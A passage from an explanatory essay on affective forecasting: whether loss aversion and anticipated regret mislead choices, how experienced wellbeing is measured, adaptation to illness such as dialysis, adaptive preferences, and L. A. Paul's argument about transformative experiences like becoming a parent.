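More often, expected loss and expected regret both favour staying. A move brings gains and losses compared with the life a person has now, and loss aversion gives the losses extra weight. People also expect to regret actions more than failures to act. Stager (2010), in *Errors in Affective Forecasting*, describes a 1982 study by Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky in which one investor loses money by switching stocks and another loses the same amount by failing to switch. Participants thought the investor who switched would feel more regret. One explanation is that having done nothing is easier to imagine than the particular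 action that would have helped. Gilovich and Medvec (1994) objected that such scenarios reveal only people's intuitions about regret, and suggested that people might actually feel more regret about things they left undone.

### How exaggerating a loss changes the choice

Suppose a year in Lisbon is equally likely to leave someone 6 points better off or 5 points worse off than a year at home, measured by how she would actually feel. On average, the move is slightly worth making:

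0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = +0.5

If she judges the good outcome correctly but expects the bad one to hurt 1.5 times as much as it would, she counts it as −7.5:

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−7.5) = −0.75

She therefore stays at home. At even odds, she makes this mistake whenever the factor by which she exaggerates the loss is more than 1.2 times the factor for the gain (6 divided by 5). If she exaggerated both by a factor of 1.5, her predicted average would be +0.75 and she would go. The difference matters because the same option can turn out well or badly. A rater comparing a familiar life with an unfamiliar one could lean towards the familiar one for the same reason.

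The −5 in the example already includes everything she would feel if the year went badly. If a loss hurts someone twice as much as an equal gain pleases her, she is right to give it twice the weight. Loss aversion is a forecasting error only to the extent that people expect losses to feel worse, relative to gains, than they actually do.

### Losses in gambling and investment

Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, tested whether people make this error with small sums of money. In their first experiment, which had 54 participants, some received $5 and played a guessing game that left them either $4 up or $4 down, then rated their happiness every 30 seconds for two minutes. Others watched a computer play and predicted how they would have felt. For most of the two minutes, the forecasters expected a loss to change their happiness significantly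 more than a gain would. They also overestimated the losers' unhappiness at every point, by more than 0.9 standard deviations. Winners were not significantly happier than losers, but only 25 people played, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In the second experiment, the same people made the forecasts and had the experience. Fifty-one students received $5 and learned that they would win another $5 or lose $3 on a coin toss. The toss was worth $1 on average, but in a pretest 16 of 21 people had refused to risk $3 on it. The students expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. As in the Lisbon example, they overestimated only the effect of the bad outcome. Those who lost felt better than they had predicted at both times, while those who won felt about as good as they had predicted.

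Kermer and her co-authors attribute the error mainly to immune neglect. They asked 27 of the students to predict what they would be thinking ten minutes after the toss. Among the 12 who lost, about 63 percent had predicted they would feel disappointed, but only 29 percent mentioned disappointment afterwards. About 42 percent had predicted they would think about the $2 they still gained, but 75 percent did.

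This consolation was unusually easy to find because the experimenters had given the students the money. Kermer and her co-authors reply that the students had not foreseen how readily they would console themselves this way. The researchers accept that losing $7,500 may hurt more than winning $10,000 pleases, but expect people would still overestimate the pain. The mismatch between questions that Levine and colleagues describe could explain part of the gap after ten minutes, but is less likely to explain the gap straight after the toss, when the students were still thinking about the loss.

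Investors show a similar pattern with their own money. In *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, Merkle (2019) analysed repeated surveys of a British bank's investors from 2008 to 2010, when their portfolios often rose and fell. The investors rated the returns they expected and, later, the returns they had received. Their ratings of expected returns were about 2.2 times as sensitive to losses as to gains. For received returns, the ratio was about 1.2, and Merkle concludes that these ratings were no more sensitive to losses than to gains.

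That difference could change an investment decision. An investor offered an equal chance of gaining 6 percent or losing 4 would refuse if her λ were 2.2, because the loss would count as 8.8, but accept if it were 1.2, because the loss would count as only 4.8. However, the surveys covered a financial crisis, and investors may have judged their own losses leniently because so many other people were losing money too.

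A review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) reports that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss averse their choices are. This suggests that loss-averse choices do not simply reflect what people feel when they lose. But it doesn't prove that mistaken forecasts cause those choices, since people may refuse bets out of habit or because they dislike uncertainty. The same review notes that people with generalised anxiety disorder are more risk averse than others but not more loss averse.

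Other findings limit the claim that people exaggerate losses in particular. Mellers and colleagues (2021) found that pain exceeded pleasure when people's reference point, the level from which they judged gains and losses, was positive, and that the reverse held when it was negative. Someone whose life at home is going well could therefore be right to expect a loss to affect her more than an equal gain.

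People can also overpredict how happy a gain will make them as much as they overpredict how unhappy a loss will make them. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), 84 Chinese students each proposed how to divide 100 yuan with another student, and neither would get anything if the other student rejected the offer. The other student did not exist, and the researchers chose at random which offers to reject. On a scale from 1 to 9, students whose offers succeeded had predicted a happiness of 7.05 and reported 6.35. Those whose offers failed had predicted an unhappiness of 6.29 and reported 5.78. The overprediction was, if anything, slightly larger for the good outcome, so it would not have biased a choice against taking a risk.

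*Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* studied events that were certain to happen in people's own lives, such as a family visit or having to pass on a bad diagnosis. On a 10-point scale, where higher was better, 295 people predicted an average of 6.99 and later reported 7.49. They were too pessimistic about both good and bad events, but more so about bad ones. This would also discourage people from taking a chance, but because they expect to feel worse than they will after either outcome, rather than because they exaggerate both the good feelings and the bad.

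### Near misses and regret

The evidence on regret is more divided. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking forward to looking backward*, tested the common belief that a near miss causes more regret than a clear failure. In the laboratory, students tried to win a $40 T-shirt by arranging household products in order of price. Each student made two arrangements and chose one to enter. Some then learned that the arrangement they had rejected was correct (a narrow loss), and others that both were wrong (a wide loss). Students who predicted their regret expected more after a narrow loss. But three minutes after the result, those who had lost narrowly reported no more regret than those who had lost widely.

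The researchers found the same mistake in a subway station. Riders expected to feel more regret and to blame themselves more if they missed a train by moments than if they missed it by several minutes. Among riders who had actually missed a train, regret did not depend on the margin. Gilbert, Morewedge and their co-authors concluded that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance that they do not actually need".

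Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, repeated the laboratory game and found the opposite. The students in the 2004 study had known that if they lost, they would get a consolation prize of a sticker worth about a dollar. Fernandez-Duque and Landers offered $10 for winning and nothing for losing, and asked about regret immediately. Participants marked their regret on a line 225 millimetres long. The table shows each group's average in millimetres, with the number of people in brackets.

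| Result | Imagined regret | Experienced regret |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow loss | 104.4 (19) | 145.5 (18) |
| Wide loss | 69.3 (16) | 66.1 (16) |

People who actually lost narrowly felt about 40 percent more regret than others had imagined. They were also more cautious in a card game straight afterwards, where 78 percent declined to risk their winnings for one more dollar, compared with 33 percent of those who had only imagined a narrow loss.

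The people who imagined losing knew they were not playing for money, which could have made their forecasts too mild. Fernandez-Duque and Landers therefore tested another small group, who believed they were real contestants when they made their forecasts. This group predicted even less regret (86.7).

A more serious problem is that 12 of the 30 people who had lost narrowly disbelieved part of what the experimenters had told them, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis. They reported an average regret of 95. Including them would lower average experienced regret from about 145 to 125, still above the forecast but much closer to it. Excluding them may also have removed some of the people who coped best, because deciding that a game was rigged is one way to avoid blaming oneself for losing.

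The two laboratory studies could both be right if regret is strong at first and soon fades. Stager's experiments support this. Participants expected to feel more regret if they failed a task alone than if they failed it in a group. Those who reported their regret immediately did feel more after failing alone, but after a delay the difference was gone. However, we can infer little from how quickly people get over a failed task or a missed T-shirt about how long they would regret a bad marriage or an abandoned career.

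The direction of the error also depends on the kind of decision. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (Sevdalis and Harvey, 2007) found that people who had made reasonable offers in a negotiation overpredicted their regret when the negotiation unexpectedly failed. Students who got better marks than they had expected slightly underpredicted their regret and overpredicted how much they would rejoice. Fernandez-Duque and Landers also cite research in which people underestimated how much they would regret following bad advice but overestimated how much they would regret refusing good advice.

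People may also underestimate how strongly they will react to the outcome of a chance they turned down, as Andrade and Van Boven (2010) found for declined gambles in *Feelings Not Forgone*. Someone who stays at home may expect to feel nothing about that choice later, then feel a pang when a colleague comes back from a wonderful year in Lisbon. She may equally feel relieved if the colleague has a miserable year, so the error favours staying only if she underestimates the pang more than the relief.

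Buechel, Zhang and colleagues (2013) suggest in *More Intense Experiences, Less Intense Forecasts* that forecasts can be too weak because living through an outcome is typically more intense than imagining it. This could apply just after a narrow loss, before people have had time to find an excuse or a consolation.

### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt studied whether people are too reluctant to make major changes in their lives, which games for small prizes can't show. Through a website, he recruited people who were struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, and let them toss a virtual coin. The result was an instruction either to make the change or to leave things as they were. People tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, and Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later.

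Many people ignored the coin, but those whose coin favoured change were about 25 percent more likely to make one. For important decisions, people who made a change were happier six months later than people who did not. That comparison is weak evidence, because people are probably more likely to leave a job when they have a better one waiting. Comparing people by their coin result is a fairer test, because chance decided which advice each person got. On important decisions, people whose coin favoured change were happier after six months than people whose coin favoured the status quo.

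Levitt could estimate the effect of a change even though many people didn't follow the coin toss. Suppose 50 percent of people make a change after one result and 40 percent after the other, and the first group is 0.2 points happier on average. If the coin affects happiness only by causing changes, the extra 10 percent must account for the whole difference, so changing raised their happiness by an average of 0.2 / 0.1, or 2 points. This estimate applies only to people whose decision depended on the coin.

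These people were close to indifferent. If they had judged their options correctly, changing and staying should have turned out about equally well for them. Those who changed did better, which suggests that these people had been too cautious. This doesn't show that people in general should quit their jobs more often, because someone who is content at work has no reason to visit a website for the undecided.

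Many participants also did not answer the later surveys. If people who made a change because of the coin toss and were unhappy with it were especially likely to drop out, the remaining answers would make change look better than it was. Those who did answer may have wanted to believe that they had chosen well. Levitt thought these problems were unlikely to explain his results. But he did not measure how people had expected to feel, so his results can't show whether an exaggerated fear of loss or regret had held them back.

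### When caution is justified

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, the test is to ask her whether it would be good to decrease it. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she should be able to explain why the present level is better than any nearby one. If she can't, she has reason to suspect that she prefers it only because it is the present level.

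Someone who works 40 hours a week might refuse to work either 35 hours for less pay or 45 hours for more. She may have a good explanation, such as having tried other schedules and found 40 hours best. But if her employer set the hours long before she arrived, it would be quite a coincidence if they suited her perfectly.

Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost or risk of a change can justify refusing it, and they add a second test to check whether it does. In their example, a chemical in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and people would accept a treatment that raises intelligence enough to cancel the effect. Later the chemical disappears, so intelligence is about to rise above its original level. If people would not then undo the treatment to prevent the rise, they apparently think higher intelligence is better. They also accepted the treatment's costs and risks to prevent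 a fall, so they need a further reason to refuse the same treatment when it would raise intelligence by the same amount.

In the earlier example, the average gain from moving to Lisbon is 0.5 points. If that figure leaves out the stress of packing and finding a flat, staying is the better choice when that stress outweighs the 0.5-point gain.

Caution can also be right when a decision is hard to reverse. If she could come home as soon as things went badly, limiting the loss to 2 points, the average value of going would rise from 0.5 to 2. But suppose she can't come back early, and can instead wait a year without losing any points and learn how the move would turn out. Going only if it would turn out well is worth 3 points on average (half of 6). Waiting would then be much better than going now, even though going now is better than never going.

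Not knowing much about a new situation is a weaker reason for caution, since the unknown part may be good or bad. It justifies caution if she has reason to think she is overlooking more problems than benefits, perhaps because her information comes from a recruiter. In the example, the move is worth making only if the chance of a good year is above about 45 percent (5/11), so a slightly optimistic estimate could lead her to go when she should stay.

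Loss aversion complicates the reversal test. The woman who works 40 hours would lose pay if she worked less and free time if she worked more. If she would really feel either loss much more strongly than the accompanying gain, she could be right to refuse both changes. But if she would feel losses only about 1.2 times as strongly as gains, as Merkle's investors did when they looked back, she would have much less reason to refuse than she expects.

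## Experienced wellbeing as the standard of error

Merkle's investors appear to have misjudged their losses because their later ratings were milder than their earlier ones. Like nearly all forecasting research, that conclusion assumes that when a forecast and a later report disagree, the report is right because the person who gave it was living through the situation. This assumption is easy to accept for a lost $3, but harder for an illness that lasts for years and may change how a patient uses a rating scale, what she wants and what she thinks a good life is.

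### Adding up moments

Economists ignored experienced utility because they believed that nobody can measure feelings and that choices already reveal everything worth knowing about them. The example of the man with the two toasters responded to the second claim. Kahneman and colleagues responded to the first by arguing that the loudness of a noise is just as private as the pain of a shock. Psychologists measure both, and reported intensity rises with the strength of the stimulus in much the same way from person to person.

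They then worked out when momentary ratings can be combined into a total for a whole episode. Three conditions are enough, apart from some technical ones:

1. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing part of an episode with a part that has a higher total improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

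If these hold, episodes rank in the order of

total utility = ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

where *u*(*t*) is the feeling at time *t* and *v* converts it into value, with *v*(0) = 0. The function *v* allows for the possibility that easing severe pain by one point matters more than easing mild pain by one point. If adding the same amount to two episodes for the same length of time never changes their order, *v* is a straight line and the total is the plain sum of feelings.

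The first condition requires a true zero. Suppose a patient rates each of the first 20 minutes of a medical procedure 2 on a scale where 5 is neutral, and each of the next 10 minutes 4. Adding the raw ratings gives 40 for the first 20 minutes and 80 for all 30, as if the extra discomfort were a benefit. If the ratings are measured from neutral, the totals are −60 and −70, so the longer procedure is worse.

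Kahneman and colleagues argue that the third condition holds even when earlier activities change later preferences. Someone who played tennis all morning may prefer a book to a strenuous walk in the afternoon, while someone who sat at a computer may prefer the walk. In their view, the morning changes how the walk feels, so the ratings already include the morning's effect.

The sum gives no value to the order of events itself. A year in Lisbon that starts at 3 and climbs to 8 has the same total as the same year in reverse. People who think the improving year is better, even after counting the hope and disappointment felt along the way, reject the sum as a measure of how good the year was. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also sees philosophical problems in these assumptions about separate periods and their order. *Back to Kahneman* raises the practical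 difficulty that few periods of life may be independent enough to add up in this way.

The calculation also assumes that a rating means the same thing in every episode compared. Kahneman and colleagues concede that this is unlikely to hold between a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. A serious illness might also change what a rating means.

### When memory disagrees with the moment

People can give two conflicting reports of the same experience. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

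Participants seem to have judged each trial by the average of its worst moment and its end. Among the 21 people whose pain clearly eased, the average rating fell from 8.5 out of 14 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90. If 8.5 was also their worst moment, the average of worst and last is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one. Yet if the pain eased steadily, the last 30 seconds added about 190 points to the total pain (30 seconds at an average rating of 6.45). Seventeen of the 21 chose to repeat the long trial.

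In one study, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and judged the whole procedure afterwards. Their later judgments correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst and last ratings, but only 0.03 with the procedure's length. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other half did.

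Kahneman and colleagues regard choosing the longer cold-water trial as a mistake, and people seem to agree when they see the comparison clearly. They almost always pick the short trial when shown descriptions of both side by side. But these were brief episodes with nothing good in them. A memory can also last far longer than the experience, and a patient who dreads her next colonoscopy less feels better at some later moments.

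A forecast can therefore match the ratings people give at the time but not their later recollections, or the reverse. The Happier Lives Institute report describes kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100. A year after the transplant, their ratings had risen by 15 points. But they also remembered their life before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time, so the gain they recalled was larger and closer to their forecast.

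### A week on dialysis

Illness is the best-studied test of whether outsiders or the people living through a situation are right about it. The dialysis patients rated their lives higher than the public did, but they might have exaggerated, perhaps to avoid seeming like complainers, or forgotten their bad hours. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* by measuring patients' moods as they happened.

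The patients had kidney failure and were on dialysis, which meant spending about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filtered their blood. The researchers matched 49 of them with 49 healthy people of similar age, education, sex and race. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, usually once every 90 minutes, and asked about their mood just before the beep. Patients answered an average of 39 times and healthy people 43 times. At the end of the week, both groups estimated their moods in various circumstances. The healthy people were told to imagine that they had been on dialysis for at least a year, so most of them were not just picturing the shock of starting it.

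| Average mood, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | |

Healthy people expected that dialysis would put them in a mildly bad mood on average, but patients were in a fairly good one. The healthy people expected their mood to be 1.21 points lower on dialysis than it was when measured, while the two groups' measured moods differed by 0.13 points. Because the sample was small, the true difference could be as large as about 0.3, so the study does not show that patients were exactly as happy as healthy people. Even a difference of 0.3 would be only a quarter of the one healthy people expected.

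Patients did not exaggerate when they recalled their week, while healthy people remembered theirs as worse than it had been. But although patients knew what living with their illness was like, they misjudged life without it. They thought their mood would have been much better, at 1.16, if they had never been ill, but the healthy people's mood was only 0.83.

Only 35 percent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so happier patients may have been more likely to volunteer. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers also gave a questionnaire to patients who refused, and those who answered rated their typical mood at 0.74. Nobody had measured the patients' mood before they fell ill, so the study can't show how far it had fallen or recovered.

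The pattern extends beyond dialysis. The Happier Lives Institute report cites a study by Walsh and Ayton in which healthy people rated their happiness at 6.3 out of 9, while people with chronic conditions such as asthma or epilepsy rated theirs at 5.9, well above the 3.9 that healthy people had guessed. ISPOR's *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life Vary* (2014) reports that the gap varies by illness, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct the public's ratings. According to the Happier Lives Institute, people also expect others to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, when the opposite is more likely.

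### Four explanations for the gap

Healthy people may misjudge life on dialysis, for example because they think only of the hours on the machine. Patients may also have adapted, so that life on dialysis actually feels better to them than it did at first. Or patients may feel worse than healthy people but use the scale differently, so that "pleasant" now means "pleasant for someone in my condition". Patients may also have come to value different things. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?*, give the example of a woman who becomes disabled, cares less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits, and is happier as a result.

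These explanations can all be partly true, but only the third would mean that the forecasting error is an illusion. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats an example of how the third could happen. A woman with chronic pain rated it 7 out of 10. After having a kidney stone, she rated the same chronic pain 5, because she had a new idea of what 10 was like.

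Lacey and colleagues tested whether patients simply give higher numbers to everything by asking people to rank conditions as well as rate them. If that were the case, patients' own illness would keep its place in the order. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The conditions ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, and included unemployment and a bad marriage. Patients ranked their own illness higher than others did, and they did not appear to use the scale differently overall.

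The evidence is stronger for diabetes than for lung disease, where the difference in ratings was barely significant on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04). The ranking test also can't distinguish people who have got used to an illness from people whose values have changed, since either would move the illness up the list.

Other studies suggest that some patients do change how they use a scale. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* compared a visual scale with a time trade-off as measures of quality of life in people with spinal cord injuries. The time trade-off measures how much of their remaining life people would give up to be healthy. On that measure, patients predicted and later recalled an improvement similar to the actual change. On the visual scale, they also predicted and recalled an improvement, but their ratings had stayed the same. They may have felt better while raising their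 standard for a good rating, or they may have remembered the past as worse than it was. The researchers say these explanations are almost impossible to separate with this method.

The sceptic's argument about patients' happiness requires that patients lowered their standards, because higher standards would hide an improvement. Interviews also provide some support for lowered standards. In 10 of the 14 studies reviewed in *Response shifting*, researchers found signs that patients had changed their standards, for instance by comparing themselves with sicker people or by lowering their expectations to avoid disappointment. But patients who expect less may also feel less disappointed, in which case their better mood is real.

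*It must be awful for them* suggests how healthy people and patients could disagree without either group misusing the scale. People judge a condition as a gain or loss from their present state. Mild lung disease is a loss to someone with healthy lungs but would be a gain to someone with a moderately severe case. A healthy person may therefore be rating the loss of health, while a patient is rating the life that follows.

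### How far people really adapt

To find out whether people adapt, researchers need to follow the same people from before the event, as long-running household surveys (panel studies) do. Lacey and colleagues acknowledge evidence, much of it from the psychologist Richard Lucas, that adaptation is sometimes incomplete and differs between people and circumstances. In 2007 Lucas used German and British panels to follow people for years before and after they became disabled. Their wellbeing fell by about 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations, depending on the panel and the severity of the disability, and recovered little.

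The dialysis study doesn't prove that people adapt to every circumstance. Dialysis patients who report good moods may differ from the people in Lucas's panels in how ill they are, or may have been unusually happy beforehand. But people who adapt only partly can still have made a forecasting error. If someone expects a disability to lower her happiness permanently by 3 points and it lowers it permanently by 1, she correctly predicts that the loss will last but overestimates its size.

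Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) found that 22 lottery winners were about as happy as their neighbours, while people paralysed in accidents were less happy but far from miserable. In a much larger survey, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) questioned Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the effect did not fade. The effect on their happiness was significantly smaller, so whether someone was right to expect a lasting benefit from winning depends partly on whether researchers ask about life satisfaction or happiness.

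The Happier Lives Institute describes a study of people who had an ostomy, an operation that reroutes waste through an opening in the abdomen. Those whose ostomy could be reversed were less satisfied with their lives than those whose ostomy was permanent, apparently because they found it harder to adapt while they still hoped to recover. Few people would conclude that surgeons should make reversible ostomies permanent, which suggests that people care about more than satisfaction.

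### Contentment with too little

The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences "adaptive" when they shift to fit what a person can get, without the person choosing to change them. In the fable, the fox can't reach the grapes and concludes that they are sour. He isn't aware of changing his mind, and he would probably change it back if he could reach them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

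The economist Amartya Sen criticised happiness as a measure of how well people are doing. He argued that people who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a happiness scale will understate how badly off they are. One of his examples is a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine, in which far fewer widows than widowers described their health as poor, although widows were a particularly deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that women who have never been allowed an education or property may not want them, and that this is no evidence that they don't need them.

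If Sen and Nussbaum are right, a forecast can be a more accurate judgment of how good a life is than the later report. An outsider who expects to be miserable in the widow's place would be wrong about how the widow feels but might be right that her life is going badly.

One reply is that some of these cases are errors of fact, as when a widow says she is healthy but is ill. Asking her how she feels at random moments of the day might reveal pain she had stopped mentioning. That reply works only if she still feels the pain. If she has really become content, a hedonist has to accept that her contentment is good for her, and can add only that she might be happier with food and medicine.

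Explaining away every cheerful report from people in hard circumstances is also risky, because it would let healthy people ignore anything disabled people said about their own lives except complaints. Elster's account offers a better test, whether the person would keep her new preference if she had more options. The dialysis patients overestimated how much happier good health would have made them. This is close to the opposite of sour grapes, in which they would have persuaded themselves that health was worthless.

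### Choosing to be less happy

People also knowingly give up happiness for other things. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. If so, experienced utility leaves out something they value.

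Some of that reluctance may be status quo bias. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave, which is a version of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Roughly half wanted to stay. This makes the original refusal weaker evidence that people value reality for its own sake. It does not show that the students who wanted to stay care only about pleasure, since leaving would mean giving up the only life they knew.

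More ordinary choices avoid some of the strangeness. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) compared what 2,699 Americans said they would choose in hypothetical decisions with what they thought would make them happier. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed 6.

The option people said they would choose matched the one they thought would make them happier 83 percent of the time, though the figure ranged from well below 50 percent to above 95 depending on the decision, the people and the wording. The mismatches were systematic. People were more likely to say they would choose the option with more money than to say it would make them happier. Their choices also depended on how much purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status they expected,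 even after allowing for their own predicted happiness. For students, the answers matched least often on decisions like the ones they considered important in their own lives. Still, predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of what people said they would choose.

Careless answers could produce some mismatches, but the main results held when the researchers checked for this by giving some people the same survey twice. A bigger question is whether people were right to choose as they did. Earlier work by Hsee and colleagues suggests that people give too little weight to how they will feel because other reasons, such as a higher salary, seem more rational. Someone who takes the better-paid job may regret having ignored her own forecast, or she may have wanted the money for her children's education rather than for her own happiness. Benjamin and colleagues can't distinguish these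 cases, because the choices were hypothetical and nobody lived with the results.

### Which forecasts are wrong

Whether these people made a mistake depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only feelings matter in themselves. Desire theorists think that a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she wants, or would want if she were well informed. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

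| Judgment | Hedonist | Desire-based | Objective-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On dialysis, I would usually be in a bad mood." | Wrong for most patients | Wrong for most patients | Wrong for most patients |
| "Dialysis would make my life much worse." | Wrong, if moods are nearly equal | Right, if it would stop her doing what she most wants | Right, if health and free time count heavily |
| "I should take the job that makes me less happy." | Wrong, unless it makes her happier later | Right, if she wants what the job brings more than happiness | Depends on which goods the job brings |
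| "I have very little, but my life is going well." | Right, if her contentment is real and lasting | Right, unless she would want more if she knew her options | Wrong, if she lacks important goods |

The first judgment is wrong on every theory of wellbeing because it predicts the patients' moods, and their moods did not match the prediction. Such a mismatch shows an error only if the prediction and the report are about the same thing, as Levine and colleagues insisted. The other three judgments are about how good a life or a choice is, and a record of moods settles them only for hedonists.

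Desire-based theories have a further problem when an experience changes what a person wants. Before her illness, a runner may want above all to keep running, but two years into dialysis she may hardly miss it. The illness is a disaster judged by her earlier desires but only a nuisance judged by her later ones. She could have predicted her mood perfectly and still not know which desires to use. The problem is especially serious when a choice changes the desires by which the person later judges it.

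Errors about feelings still matter to people who aren't hedonists, since most of them want to be happy and happiness appears on most objective lists. Riis and colleagues accept that healthy people may fear illness because of its effect on their achievements or identity, but point out that anyone who also cares about mood will misjudge the illness if she mispredicts her mood. Someone who refuses dialysis because she expects constant misery is probably mistaken about a fact that matters on all three theories, though she may have predicted her moods correctly if she refuses because she doesn't want to spend nine hours a week attached to a machine.

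## Transformative experience: choices that change the chooser's values

Having a first child can change what a woman wants, so she may later judge the decision by different desires from the ones she had when she made it. She also has no experience of loving her own child to base a forecast on. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people can't make such decisions rationally in the way they would like to, by imagining what each future would be like and choosing the best one.

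### What a transformation changes

In Paul's main example, someone gets a single chance to become a vampire. Vampires are immortal and very strong, but they have to avoid the sun and drink blood, which now comes from cows and chickens. All her friends have already become vampires. They love it and urge her to join them, but they say they can't explain to a human what it is like.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person learns something from it that she could not have learned without an experience of that kind. Tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit, is a small example. Some people find it delicious and others disgusting, and a newcomer can't learn from a description how it will taste to her. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what a person most cares about. Someone who rejoins the army after ten years away already knows what the life is like,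 but rejoining may still change her values. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. Her real-life examples include having a first child and, for a man deaf from birth who has built his life around the Deaf community, getting a cochlear implant.

Transformative experiences pose a different problem from misprediction. A football fan can imagine her team winning, and researchers can check her forecast by asking how she feels afterward. If Paul is right, a childless woman can't imagine parenthood in this way, so her questionnaire rating is either a guess or an inference from other people's reports. Her later report can't simply correct the forecast either, because her values will have changed. That change may be permanent, whereas the Amsterdam office workers who chose snacks would be hungry again the next day.

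### The argument in steps

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out an early version of Paul's argument, which concerns only epistemic transformation. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Some decisions, such as whether to become a parent, may lead to an epistemically transformative experience.
2. Before such an experience, a person does not know what it would be like.
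3. If she does not know what it would be like, she can't rationally judge its subjective value, meaning how good it would be for her to live through it.
4. If she can't judge its subjective value, she can't rationally choose between an option that may lead to it and one that does not.
5. She therefore can't make these decisions rationally.

This version of the argument applies to far more than parenthood. Dougherty and colleagues point out that accepting a first date has some chance of leading to children, so if the argument were right, no one could rationally decide whether to go.

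Paul's book concentrates on high-stakes decisions and adds the problem of personal transformation. Even if the childless woman could put a value on parenthood today, she might value it differently once she was a parent, and it is unclear which value she should use. Paul accepts that people can decide by consulting statistics about how others have fared, but she objects that most people want to base the decision on what the life would be like for them, which this method leaves out.

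### Learning from people who have done it

Dougherty and colleagues reject the third step. They argue that a person can judge how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Few people know what torture feels like, but everyone has good reason to avoid it.

In one of their examples, a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have been inside, and all say they greatly valued it. A newcomer has no idea what happens in the closet, but she can reasonably expect to enjoy it. Similarly, if half of all people quite like durian and half find it slightly nauseating, someone who has never tried it should give herself a 50 percent chance of liking it.

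She can also learn from behaviour, just as people who see a dog racing along a beach conclude that it is happy. She can compare the new experience with familiar ones too. A kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about how much he would enjoy being a parent, even though caring for other people's children is not the same.

Paul replies with the example of Anne, who has always thought a child would make her miserable but has one because the evidence indicates that it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this a bizarre way to decide. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, because they think Anne has simply learned that her earlier belief was wrong. They add that a decision can be "first-personal" either because it rests on imagining the experience from the inside or because it aims to satisfy the person's own preferences. Anne's decision is first-personal in the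 second sense, and they see nothing inauthentic about it.

This seems right when the reports agree, as they do about torture. Reports about parenthood vary, and a prospective parent may not know which parents she resembles. Dougherty and colleagues accept that such evidence can be too thin or too mixed to support a precise estimate, but they say the same is true in many familiar cases. For example, if a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, nobody can say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. The psychologist Paul Bloom also takes up the dispute in *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), an imaginary argument with a vampire. The main disagreement is about how much other people's experiences should influence the choice.

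### Uncertainty and expected value

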